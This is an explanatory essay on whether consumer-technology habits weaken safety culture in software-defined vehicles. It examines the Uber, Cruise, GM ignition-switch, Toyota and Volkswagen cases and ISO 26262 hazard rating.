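# Consumer-technology habits in carmaking and the safety of software-defined vehicles

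## What is a software-defined vehicle, and what is a safety culture?

A software-defined vehicle is a car whose main functions depend on software that the maker can change after the sale. The maker sends a new version over the mobile network, called an over-the-air update, which may change how the car brakes, charges or displays its speed. Carmakers took this method from the phone and computer industries, along with several of those industries' working habits. Whether those habits are safe in a car depends partly on the car's design and partly on how its maker reaches decisions when safety competes with cost, speed or convenience. Safety engineers use the term "safety culture" for the shared habits that determine these decisions.

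The phrase "software-defined vehicle" became common around the early 2020s and has no agreed definition. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) reviews the competing definitions and identifies two essential properties. Software manages all the physical components, and a central high-performance computer controls the vehicle. The paper's full definition also requires "high standards of security and reliability". A car with insecure or unreliable software would therefore not count as a software-defined vehicle, which makes the definition poorly suited to asking whether such vehicles are safe. The plainer sense, a vehicle whose software the maker can change after the sale, does not assume that the vehicle is safe.

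### From separate control units to central computers

A control unit is a computer in the car that runs one function or a group of them, such as the brakes or the centre screen. Carmakers added units as they added functions. A timeline in *Functional Safety* (Khabbaz Saberi, 2020) shows about 10 units in the 1996 Volkswagen Passat, about 40 in the 2005 Passat and about 70 by 2010. The most advanced cars may now have more than 100, according to Liotou and colleagues. A supplier typically developed a unit's hardware and software together and delivered them to the carmaker as a finished part.

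The units exchange messages over shared wires. The most important network is the Controller Area Network (CAN), which dates from 1987 and links the engine, transmission and safety systems. Every unit on the wire receives every message and uses the ones relevant to it. A simpler network, LIN, connects small devices that are close together. The arrangement is cheap and proven, but CAN carries little data and has weak security, and each new function tends to require another unit and more cable. Changing a function after the sale meant getting new software from the supplier and installing it in a workshop, usually during the car's mechanical service.

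Carmakers have moved away from this design in steps. Many first grouped the control units by function (powertrain, body, entertainment, driver assistance) and put one controller over each group. The newer zonal design groups them by location. For example, a zone controller in the front left corner supplies power to the nearby sensors, motors and remaining control units, and connects them to a central computer over Ethernet, which carries gigabits per second. Liotou and colleagues credit the zonal design with shorter, lighter wiring and fewer control units. But the software becomes harder to coordinate, and the central computer has to meet strict deadlines and is a bigger target for attackers.

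Software-defined vehicles still use much of the technology found in older cars. Hietala, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* that CAN and LIN networks remain good enough for local communication. They think it is a mistake to call a vehicle "a computer" when it is still a network of highly specialised ones.

A modem connects the car's central computer to the maker's servers over the mobile network. The computer sends data from the car's sensors and receives new software. Before releasing a new version, the maker compiles it, checks that it is compatible with the hardware and the other programs, and tests it in a simulator. The car then verifies where the file came from and whether it arrived intact, installs it, and returns to the previous version if the installation fails.

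Liotou and colleagues distinguish updates to core software, including that of the brakes and steering, from updates to applications such as navigation and entertainment, which need less rigorous testing and reach cars faster. Lighter testing is sensible for a music player, but less so once the same screen also shows the speedometer, the reversing camera and the demister button, because an "application" update can then affect how well the driver sees the road.

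### One command in two designs

Suppose the car ahead stops suddenly and the driver does not react. In the older design, a control unit attached to the front radar calculates that a collision is near and sends a brake request over the CAN wire. The brake control unit checks that the request is plausible and runs the pump that builds up brake pressure at the wheels. Different suppliers may have written the radar and brake programs, and neither changes until a mechanic reloads it.

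In a zonal car, the radar and cameras send their measurements through the nearest zone controller to the central computer. A program there combines the measurements, calculates how hard the car must brake, and sends that request over Ethernet through a zone controller to the brake unit. In most cars a hydraulic link still joins the brake pedal to the wheels, so the driver can stop even if the central computer fails. But the maker can now overnight replace the program that triggers the braking in every car of that model on the road.

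Either chain can break at many points. Khabbaz Saberi and colleagues mapped such failures for trucks that drive themselves in a platoon, a convoy with very short gaps. They started with a truck that slows down less than it should and worked backwards to possible causes, such as a radar that overstates the distance, a corrupted message between two programs, or a brake module that does not carry out the request. Covering all 11 safety goals for a truck on its own took diagrams with 353 nodes. An update can change the software behind several of those nodes at once, and someone has to work out which parts of the analysis still hold.

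In an older car, a driver who wants warm air on the windscreen turns a knob wired to the climate control unit, which starts the fan. In a newer one, the driver touches a button on the screen. A program on the central computer identifies the button from the position of the finger and passes the request to a separate climate program, which sends a command to the fan through a zone controller.

Engineers build the software from separate modules so that they can add or remove functions without rebuilding the whole system. The maker can add a voice command, or start charging for heated seats, without changing the hardware. It can also move the demister button from where the driver has learned to find it. If the screen program crashes, the button disappears until the program restarts.

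### Safety culture

In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded during a test. Investigators named a poor safety culture as a root cause, and Khabbaz Saberi dates research on the concept from that finding. Aviation, health care, railways and the energy industry took up the concept. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1998), an organisation developing a safety culture begins by basing safety solely on rules and regulations, then makes good safety performance one of its own goals, and eventually treats that performance as something it can always improve.

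The idea of safety culture came late to carmaking, and Khabbaz Saberi still called it "relatively new" in automotive research and development in 2020. The industry's definition is in ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. O'Reilly's chapter *Safety Culture* summarises that definition as the enduring values, attitudes, motivations and knowledge of an organisation that puts safety ahead of competing goals in its decisions and behaviour.

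Part 2 of the standard turns this into a duty. A company that claims compliance must "create, foster, and sustain a safety culture", in the wording that Omnex's *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019), a training course, reproduces. Neighbouring clauses oblige the company to provide the necessary resources, to learn from experience in the field, and to give the people responsible for safety enough authority to do their work. An annex then pairs signs of a poor culture with signs of a good one. Three of the pairs, in paraphrase:

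| Poor safety culture | Good safety culture |
|---|---|
| Cost and schedule always come before safety and quality. | Safety has the highest priority. |
| Nobody can trace who was accountable for a safety decision. | The company's process makes accountability traceable. |
| The people whose work is under review have undue influence over the reviewers. | The process has adequate checks and balances. |

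The pairs are only guidance. Under the general rules in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), such informative material "shall not be interpreted as a requirement itself". A company must have a safety culture, but nothing in the table fixes the point at which an assessor should conclude that it has none. In *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a mailing-list discussion, the safety engineer Michael Pont (2018) quoted the requirement and added that many organisations he works with, in different sectors, show little or no evidence of such a culture. That is one consultant's impression, though it is hard to see what in the clause itself would have let an assessor identify these organisations.

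Could anyone measure it? Khabbaz Saberi tried, with a questionnaire for a research department at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Employees respond to statements about matters such as management's commitment, the flow of information and freedom from blame. Each employee's score is

score = 1/2 + Σ(w × s × q) / (4 × Σw)

where q is the answer to a question, from −2 to 2, s is +1 if agreement is a good sign and −1 if it is a bad one, and w is the weight of the question for that employee's role. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the organisation's score is the average over its respondents. A score up to 0.5 counts as "pathological", the lowest of five levels, where people see safety as a burden. A score above 0.9 counts as "generative", where staff and managers constantly work to improve it.

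Khabbaz Saberi presents these thresholds as an initial educated estimate, and they produce odd results. An employee who answers every question neutrally scores exactly 0.5, so a company where everyone answered that way would rank as pathological. A bigger problem is that a questionnaire records what staff are willing to report about themselves and their managers, which may be a poor guide to what happens in the week before a launch. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* proposes also tracking operating figures, such as how often an automated system disengages. These are harder to make look good, but they describe the product more than the organisation.

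*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters, cites the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers often treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. The paper argues that culture affects which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but that whether those actions change anything depends on authority, incentives and how the organisation makes decisions. A carmaker's written safety policy is therefore weak evidence of its safety culture. It would be more useful to know who can stop a software release and whether anyone has lost a bonus for doing so.

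### Five habits of consumer technology

The car industry itself compares its products with phones. Hietala and colleagues found this comparison in the research literature, along with the idea that selling a car is only the start of a stream of income. They cite an estimate of €20 billion in potential revenue from automotive software updates. Phone makers and app developers have worked this way for years, and the habits make sense in their own trade.

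- Release early and patch. No developer can test an app on every phone in every situation. Thousands of users will expose the remaining faults within days, most of the faults cost them a restart, and a repair can follow in the same week.
- Experiment on users. The developer gives two randomly chosen groups different versions and compares what they do. This is better evidence than opinion in a meeting, and the group with the worse version loses a little time.
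- Log data by default. Storage is cheap, and engineers cannot know in advance which record will explain a crash.
- Earn revenue after the sale. Servers and updates cost money for as long as people use the product, and subscriptions or paid extras cover that cost when the purchase price is low or zero.
- End support after a few years. Most owners replace their phones by then, and every old model that stays in the programme adds to the testing of each new release.

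### How a car differs from a phone

A software freeze that would merely irritate someone using an app can injure people when it happens in a car, because a car is heavy and fast. A two-tonne car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres every second and carries about 900 kilojoules of kinetic energy, which it has to shed before it can stop. If the program that triggers the brakes freezes for two seconds, the car travels 60 metres in that time, and a patch the following week comes too late for anyone it hits.

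The user of an app has clicked on its terms and can delete it, but a cyclist has no contract with the maker of the car behind and no way of knowing which software version it is running. An experiment that compares two settings for automatic braking therefore involves everyone on the road nearby, including people who may never have agreed to anything.

Many cars also stay in use for 10 to 20 years and pass through several owners. Support that the phone industry considers long would leave such a car without new security patches in the middle of its life. Hietala and colleagues conclude that cars need a different approach to development and regulation from the one that worked for mobile phones, because they last longer and have safety-critical functions.

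The car industry's older practice is not a safe default either. If software can't be updated remotely, a known fault stays in the car until the owner visits a workshop, and some owners never do. An over-the-air update can reach those cars, and logged data can reveal a fault before it has caused many crashes. Hietala and colleagues write that both the pace of Silicon Valley and the car industry's tradition of rigorous testing have limitations.

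Cars are also subject to laws that have no close equivalent for apps. In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker may sell it, which is called type approval. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicles meet federal standards and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts afterwards. When a car has a safety defect or breaches a safety standard, the maker must notify the owners and provide a free remedy. This counts as a recall even if the remedy is an over-the-air update.

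## Do technology companies bring a weaker safety culture to carmaking?

Critics say technology companies bring their habits into carmaking along with their software, and give safety lower priority when it conflicts with speed or cost. This is true only if those habits carry over from one industry to the other and are worse than the ones they replace. There is good evidence that working methods carry over, but whether they are worse is far less clear. Uber and Cruise, both run like technology companies, failed badly while testing driverless cars, but traditional carmakers have ignored or hidden dangerous faults for years.

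### How habits travel

Joint ventures provide the clearest record. In November 2024, Volkswagen and Rivian, a young American electric carmaker, started an equally owned company in Palo Alto, California. Volkswagen then moved development of the software architecture for its next generation of cars from Cariad, its own software subsidiary, to the new company. The design builds on Rivian's zonal system. Rivian's R2, which reached its first customers in June 2026, already uses the venture's technology, and Volkswagen plans to follow with a small electric car in 2027.

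Volkswagen has handed the central software of its future cars to a joint venture built around Rivian's design. It is unclear which safety habits came with the design. Rivian is itself a carmaker, subject to the same US recall law as Volkswagen, and each company supplies one of the venture's two chief executives.

Suppliers of chips, operating systems and cloud services bring their methods too. BMW, Volvo Cars and Hyundai contributed to the World Economic Forum briefing paper *Unlocking Safety and Innovation in Vehicle Software* (2023), alongside Google, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmaker Qualcomm and the software company Red Hat. The paper recommends "cloud-native principles" for cars. Engineers would split the software into many small services and update each one separately, as cloud companies do. They would test a new service in the cloud and could send it to a car while the car is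 running. Safety-critical and ordinary programs would mostly share the same computers.

The paper gives safety as one reason for this approach, since a fault in a small service is easier to contain. But it says that functions that must respond within a fixed time, such as the stability control that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, need "isolated handling in the foreseeable future", and that safety-critical programs need longer validation than the rest. The paper is good evidence that technology suppliers want carmakers to adopt their methods and that carmakers are willing. However, it is a statement of intent from companies with products to sell, and a carmaker in a hurry could treat fewer programs as safety-critical.

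The case for the other channels is weaker. Engineers and managers do move between the industries, but it is hard to trace a particular safety decision to where someone used to work. The best-documented moves went the other way. After their crashes, Cruise brought in experienced managers from General Motors, and Uber hired people with more than 20 years in safety management. The influence of investors is inferred. If they value a carmaker as a software firm, its managers have a reason to announce functions early and charge for them monthly. Without an example of a release that went out too soon for the sake of the share price, this is evidence only of a motive.

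### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

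| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman. The software classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object. The software treated it as stationary. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The software classed her as a bicycle, and then predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane. |
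| 1.5 | It classed her as "other" again, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classed her as a bicycle directly ahead. Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software suppressed braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and started a plan to slow the car gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h). |

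Each time the object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict a path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's trainers taught operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them on the road. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

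The engineers had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. They had also capped the braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. The brakes therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, which was more time than remained. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard to make it less severe. Uber relied on the operator instead, but the car gave her no warning when the delay began.

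Uber had switched off the XC90's standard automatic emergency braking because the system's radar might interfere with Uber's own. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

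The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that people are very poor at supervising automation that rarely fails, and that Uber had done little about this. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking Uber's rule on phone use in the 11 months to February 2018.

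Uber's driverless-car group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in that work. The NTSB attributed the group's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to address their inattention to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient supervision of the testing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 crashes and incidents before the fatal one involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor.

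Uber stopped testing the next day and resumed nine months later. By then its engineers had changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The software now kept its tracking history, allowed for jaywalkers and braked to soften a crash it could not avoid. A second operator was back in the car. Most of these remedies needed no new invention, although it is much easier to know what to fix after a crash. Uber could have had them earlier if someone with authority had asked what would happen when both the software and the operator failed.

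### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi also hit her. Its software wrongly registered a side impact, so instead of making an emergency stop the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injuring her. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise hired, also found a mapping error. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move across.

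More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles and other officials the next day. At those meetings Cruise's staff played a video of the crash, or tried to, and let it "speak for itself" without mentioning the dragging. In three meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. On 24 October the California department suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

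Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. Cruise published the main findings word for word. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They found that managers had focused on correcting news stories that blamed the taxi for the first impact, and had kept giving journalists an incomplete account. The evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead officials. The blogger Luu, who published notes on the full report, thought four out of five news stories about it were probably by people who had not read it.

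The finding on intent deserves caution because Cruise paid the investigators and the finding concerned its conduct at the briefings. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false written report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

It is also hard to say whose culture failed. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors owned 80% of Cruise. The carmaker had a century of experience and the right to insist on its own standards, but its managers took over parts of Cruise's legal, government and press work only after the crash. General Motors had arguably bought a company with bad habits and not corrected them, though its own record with regulators gives little reason to think that closer supervision would have made Cruise more open.

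### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A bump or a heavy key ring could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power assistance for steering and brakes, and could make the airbags fail in a crash. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a Cobalt that stalled on the company's test track in 2004, ten years before the recall, when the driver's knee grazed the key fob.

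General Motors asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate its faulty ignition switch. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, Valukas (2014) told the US Senate that a single engineer had approved the switch although it fell far below the company's own specification. Other engineers knew about the stalls but did not regard them as a safety issue, because they did not understand that the key position that stalled the car also disabled the airbags. They debated whether a repair was worth its cost. In 2006 the first engineer approved a stiffer switch without changing its part number. Colleagues who compared crash records then spent years trying to explain why newer cars with apparently the same switch did so much better.

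People outside General Motors had linked the ignition switch to the airbag failures by 2007. The company's staff understood what had happened only in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart. General Motors did not recall the car for another ten months.

The culture behind this delay is unusually well documented. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes Valukas on the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) reproduces slides from a 2008 training session for GM engineers that list words to avoid in reports, including "safety", "defect", "dangerous" and "rolling sarcophagus". Engineers were to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

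Some of the advice in the slides is sensible. A note that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for several minutes is more useful to a repair team than "scary for the customer". The slides also tell staff to make sure that identified risks are dealt with. But if engineers learn not to write "safety" or "defect", a carmaker can more easily put off deciding that a defect is related to safety. Once it makes that decision, US law gives it five working days to notify NHTSA. General Motors admitted that it had missed the deadline and paid the maximum penalty of $35 million, about $16 for each of the 2.19 million cars in the recall. It later agreed to a $900 million settlement with the US Department of Justice, according to Gulf Times.

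The usual figure for the harm, 124 deaths, is uncertain. It comes from the compensation fund that General Motors set up, whose final report Autoblog (2015) reprinted. Families filed 473 death claims and the fund accepted 124, while General Motors had acknowledged 13 deaths. To pay quickly, the fund did no engineering analysis of whether the switch had caused a particular death. It also ignored the driver's conduct, though 92 of the 124 files contained clear evidence of factors such as speeding, drink or an unfastened seat belt. Some of the 124 people may have died for other reasons, and some families with a good claim may never have applied.

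In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, called Valukas's work damage control. It objected that he had interviewed nobody about the original choice of switch in 2001, and said that stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls. If so, the engineers' belief that a stall was a mere inconvenience is hard to excuse as an honest misunderstanding. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, the regulator also failed to pursue the defect, even after a report it had commissioned clearly explained it.

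### Toyota's throttle and Volkswagen's diesels

With the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine's throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Drivers later complained that their cars had sped up by themselves, and in 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA's engineers studied the circuits, the software and the effect of electrical interference. They also found that complaints about all manufacturers rose immediately after news coverage of Toyota's recalls, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of faults.

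In February 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The known causes were pedals that stuck or became trapped.

An Oklahoma jury reached a different conclusion in October 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013), the jury found that electronic defects had caused the crash and that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others. Claims Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3M Verdict* (2013) reports that Toyota strongly disagreed with the verdict and settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

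The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he describes leading seven engineers through Toyota's source code in a secure room from January 2012 and writing a report of more than 800 pages. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm that follows such cases, lists some of the faults that he and a second expert, Philip Koopman, described in court. They said that a single bit in memory could flip, and that a task, one of the small programs that run side by side in the engine computer, could stop running, which would also disable a failsafe.

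The two findings conflict less than they appear to. NASA looked for a fault that could explain accelerations across a whole fleet and did not find one, which does not prove that none existed. The jury had to decide whether a defect was the more likely explanation of one crash, and the evidence included skid marks that the plaintiffs' lawyers took as proof of braking. No one has reproduced the alleged software failure in Bookout's car. The case is therefore weak evidence of a deadly software fault, but it is better evidence about Toyota's development process, because two experts found serious weaknesses in the code, whether or not these caused the crash.

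In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide carried the software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. The harm came from polluted air rather than crashes, so the case reveals little about how carefully Volkswagen's engineers handled brakes. But it shows that a traditional carmaker could deliberately deceive regulators for years despite its formal reviews, and investigators found nothing comparable at Uber or Cruise.

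### What technology companies do better

Cruise updated its software and filed a recall in the month after the crash. General Motors recalled the Cobalt ten months after it understood the fault and about a decade after it first saw the stalls. The comparison makes Cruise look better than it should, because Cruise ran its own fleet and had already lost its permit. Quick repairs can also be dangerous if an update fails. Still, a company that expects to find faults after release has a reason to build a way to correct them.

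Detailed logs made the Tempe investigation possible by letting the NTSB establish, to a tenth of a second, what the software had registered. In the Bookout trial, by contrast, the lawyers argued over marks on the road. After the Toyota inquiry, NHTSA considered requiring event data recorders in all passenger cars. Software companies also record every change to a program, with its date and author. If General Motors had tracked its ignition switch this way, the 2006 change could not have confused its investigators for seven years.

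Another practice is the bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who report a security flaw. In 2007, outsiders worked out that the Cobalt's switch affected its airbags, but they had no similar way to report this to General Motors. A bounty for security flaws would not have covered a mechanical switch, but General Motors lacked the attitude behind such programmes, that outsiders may know something useful about a company's product.

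Many software companies also hold blameless reviews after a failure. The people involved write down what they saw, what they did and why it seemed right at the time, and the company promises not to punish them for what they report. Reviewers then look for changes to the system that would prevent a repeat. The method works because the people involved know facts that no one else does, and they will hold those facts back if they could lose their jobs for being honest.

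Carmakers have a harder time reviewing failures frankly because, when a failure kills people, a frank review can become evidence against the company that wrote it. In its slides, General Motors reproduced internal memos from Ford and DaimlerChrysler that had become public, one of them at a trial, and told engineers to imagine their own words in a major newspaper. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages, but a carmaker's own review has no such general protection.

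### Just culture

A promise never to punish anyone would also be wrong where lives are at stake. "Just culture" tries to keep the openness of a blameless review while still holding people responsible for recklessness. Under this approach, an acceptable human error, such as misreading a display, calls for a better design. At-risk behaviour, such as a shortcut that has become routine, calls for coaching and a look at why people take the shortcut. Discipline is reserved for reckless conduct, in which someone knowingly disregards a serious danger.

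The Tempe operator was watching a television show while supervising a two-tonne test car, which seems reckless and was a dismissal offence under Uber's rules. But occasional checks caught 18 people breaking the same rule, and firing nine of them and retraining the others did not deal with the cause. A just culture would have treated the 18 cases as information about the job, which required one person to sit alone at night and watch a car that nearly always drove without needing help.

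*Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations*, a 2026 paper by Michael Wagner and Michele Gittleman from the engineering society SAE, proposes a way to build safety culture into daily work. It starts from UL 4600, a standard that requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Wagner and Gittleman would assign the standard's clauses to particular processes in the company and attach safety performance indicators to them, such as how accurately the system perceives objects or how plausible its predictions are. When an indicator crossed its threshold, the company would investigate and learn from the result instead of looking for someone to blame.

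Uber's logs contained the data needed for such an indicator. An object that changes from vehicle to bicycle to "other" within four seconds clearly indicates poor perception, and counting such changes across the fleet might have exposed the problem long before March 2018. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and a company short of time can choose lenient ones. Staff can also influence the numbers. If operators think that each intervention counts against their team, they may wait too long before taking the wheel. The indicators are reliable only if the company already has a just culture, so they can't create one by themselves.

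### Comparing the two industries

These cases came to light because people were hurt or a regulator caught the company, so they are a poor sample of either industry. Including other companies could lead to a different conclusion. One example is Waymo, a sister company of Google that has carried passengers in driverless cars for years. Tesla's driver assistance would count against either technology companies or carmakers, depending on how one classifies Tesla. Case studies can show how a particular culture allowed a particular failure, as the NTSB's account of Uber does very well. They can't establish the rate of such failures, because nobody knows how many companies with equally poor habits have so far avoided both accidents and regulatory action.

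A fair comparison must apply the same measure to both industries, which the investigations described here did not do. The NTSB judged Uber against a safety management system, a framework from aviation whose four parts are policy, risk management, assurance that the controls work, and promotion of safety among staff. Valukas and Quinn Emanuel addressed narrower questions, the first about a late recall and the second about dealings with regulators. Khabbaz Saberi's questionnaire could in principle be used in both industries, but only as a start.

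A better study would ask engineers at carmakers, suppliers and technology companies the same questions before anything has gone wrong, then track the companies' recalls and crashes for several years. It would also need company records that show, for example, how long it takes to answer a safety concern and how often an engineer's objection delays a release. General Motors in 2005 might well have scored worse on these measures than Uber in 2018.

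## What do functional-safety standards require, and what do they leave out?

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, requires companies to create a safety culture and sets out how they must develop electronics and software. Its requirements are strict wherever a malfunction could injure someone. But it does not apply to a function that works as its designers intended, even if the design is bad. Several habits that carmakers have taken from consumer technology, such as collecting data by default or moving controls to a screen, produce such functions.

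ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011 as the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. The second edition replaced it in December 2018 and is still current.

### Rating a hazard

Engineers start by defining the "item", a system or group of systems that performs a vehicle function. The item might be the drive system of an electric car, with its pedal sensors, control unit, power electronics and motor. They record what it does, where it ends and what it exchanges with other systems. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), this definition comes before the hazard analysis and the "functional safety concept", a first plan for keeping the item safe.

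In the hazard analysis, engineers list the ways each function could go wrong. For example, the motor might deliver too much power, too little, none at all, or power in the wrong direction. They combine each malfunction with driving situations, such as a motorway in heavy traffic or a car park full of pedestrians. They treat the item as if it had no safety mechanisms of its own, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains. Otherwise, a planned backup could lower the grade that determines how good the backup has to be.

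Each combination that could injure someone gets three ratings. The percentages below come from the standard's guidance.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E): share of driving time spent in the situation | Controllability (C): share of people who could avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very small | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% | 90% or more |
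| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% | Under 90% |
| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% | (not used) |

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strictly the company must develop the function. There is a shortcut that gives the same answer, most of which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) spells out. Add the three numbers:

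| S + E + C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | ASIL D | ASIL C | ASIL B | ASIL A | QM |

QM stands for "quality management" and means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough. Each scale also has a zero, for example when an event injures nobody, and an event rated zero on any scale gets no ASIL. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, only one leads to ASIL D and 18 lead to QM.

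Adding the ratings for exposure and for the share of people who fail to avoid the harm is a crude way of multiplying probabilities, because each step on either scale is roughly a factor of ten. Severity has no such unit, since nobody has established that a death is ten times as bad as a severe injury. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) adds that exposure is ambiguous, because it can mean either how often a situation occurs or how long it lasts. A commuter who drives over a level crossing every day meets it on almost every trip (E4) but spends well under 1% of the driving time on it (E2), so the choice of meaning changes the result by two grades.

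The grade does not depend on how often the part is likely to fail, so a carmaker cannot get a lower grade for its braking software by arguing that the software rarely fails. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, considers this one of the standard's strengths over IEC 61508, which uses failure rates.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists typical ASIL ratings. An airbag that inflates for no reason is rated D, as are some kinds of unwanted braking, acceleration and steering. Failure of the brake lights or reversing camera is rated B, and loss of both rear lights is rated A.

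### Losing drive power on a motorway

Suppose a malfunction cuts the drive power of a car on a motorway, as happened to some Jeep hybrids after an over-the-air update in 2025. The steering and brakes still work. Four engineers could rate the event in four ways:

| Engineer's judgement | S | E | C | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry may hit the car from behind, and many drivers could not get out of its way. | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
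| The crash would be as bad, but at least nine in ten drivers would coast to the side in time. | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Practically every driver would coast to the side in time. | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Practically every driver would cope, following traffic would brake before any impact, and the danger exists only in dense traffic. | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | QM |

These judgements are all plausible, yet they lead to anything from the strictest treatment in the standard to no special treatment. Crash statistics can help with rating severity, and the German carmakers' association VDA publishes tables of common driving situations for rating exposure. Controllability is the hardest to settle, because there are no public statistics on how many drivers can handle a particular malfunction.

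A company could test whether drivers cope by using volunteers on a closed track, but the number of volunteers needed quickly becomes impractical. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers cope, 29 out of 29 would have to succeed. To show it for 99% of drivers, 299 out of 299 would have to succeed. A C1 rating therefore tends to rest on the engineers' judgement.

An engineer can also change the result by describing the situation more narrowly. Driving above 130 km/h in heavy traffic, with poor visibility and on a slippery road, takes up about 1% of driving time at most, which rates E2. The scores for even a fatal crash that most drivers could not avoid then add up to only 8, or ASIL B. The standard limits this by using the worst grade across all situations. It also forbids engineers to divide situations so finely that a grade becomes inappropriately low, but leaves them to decide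 what counts as inappropriate.

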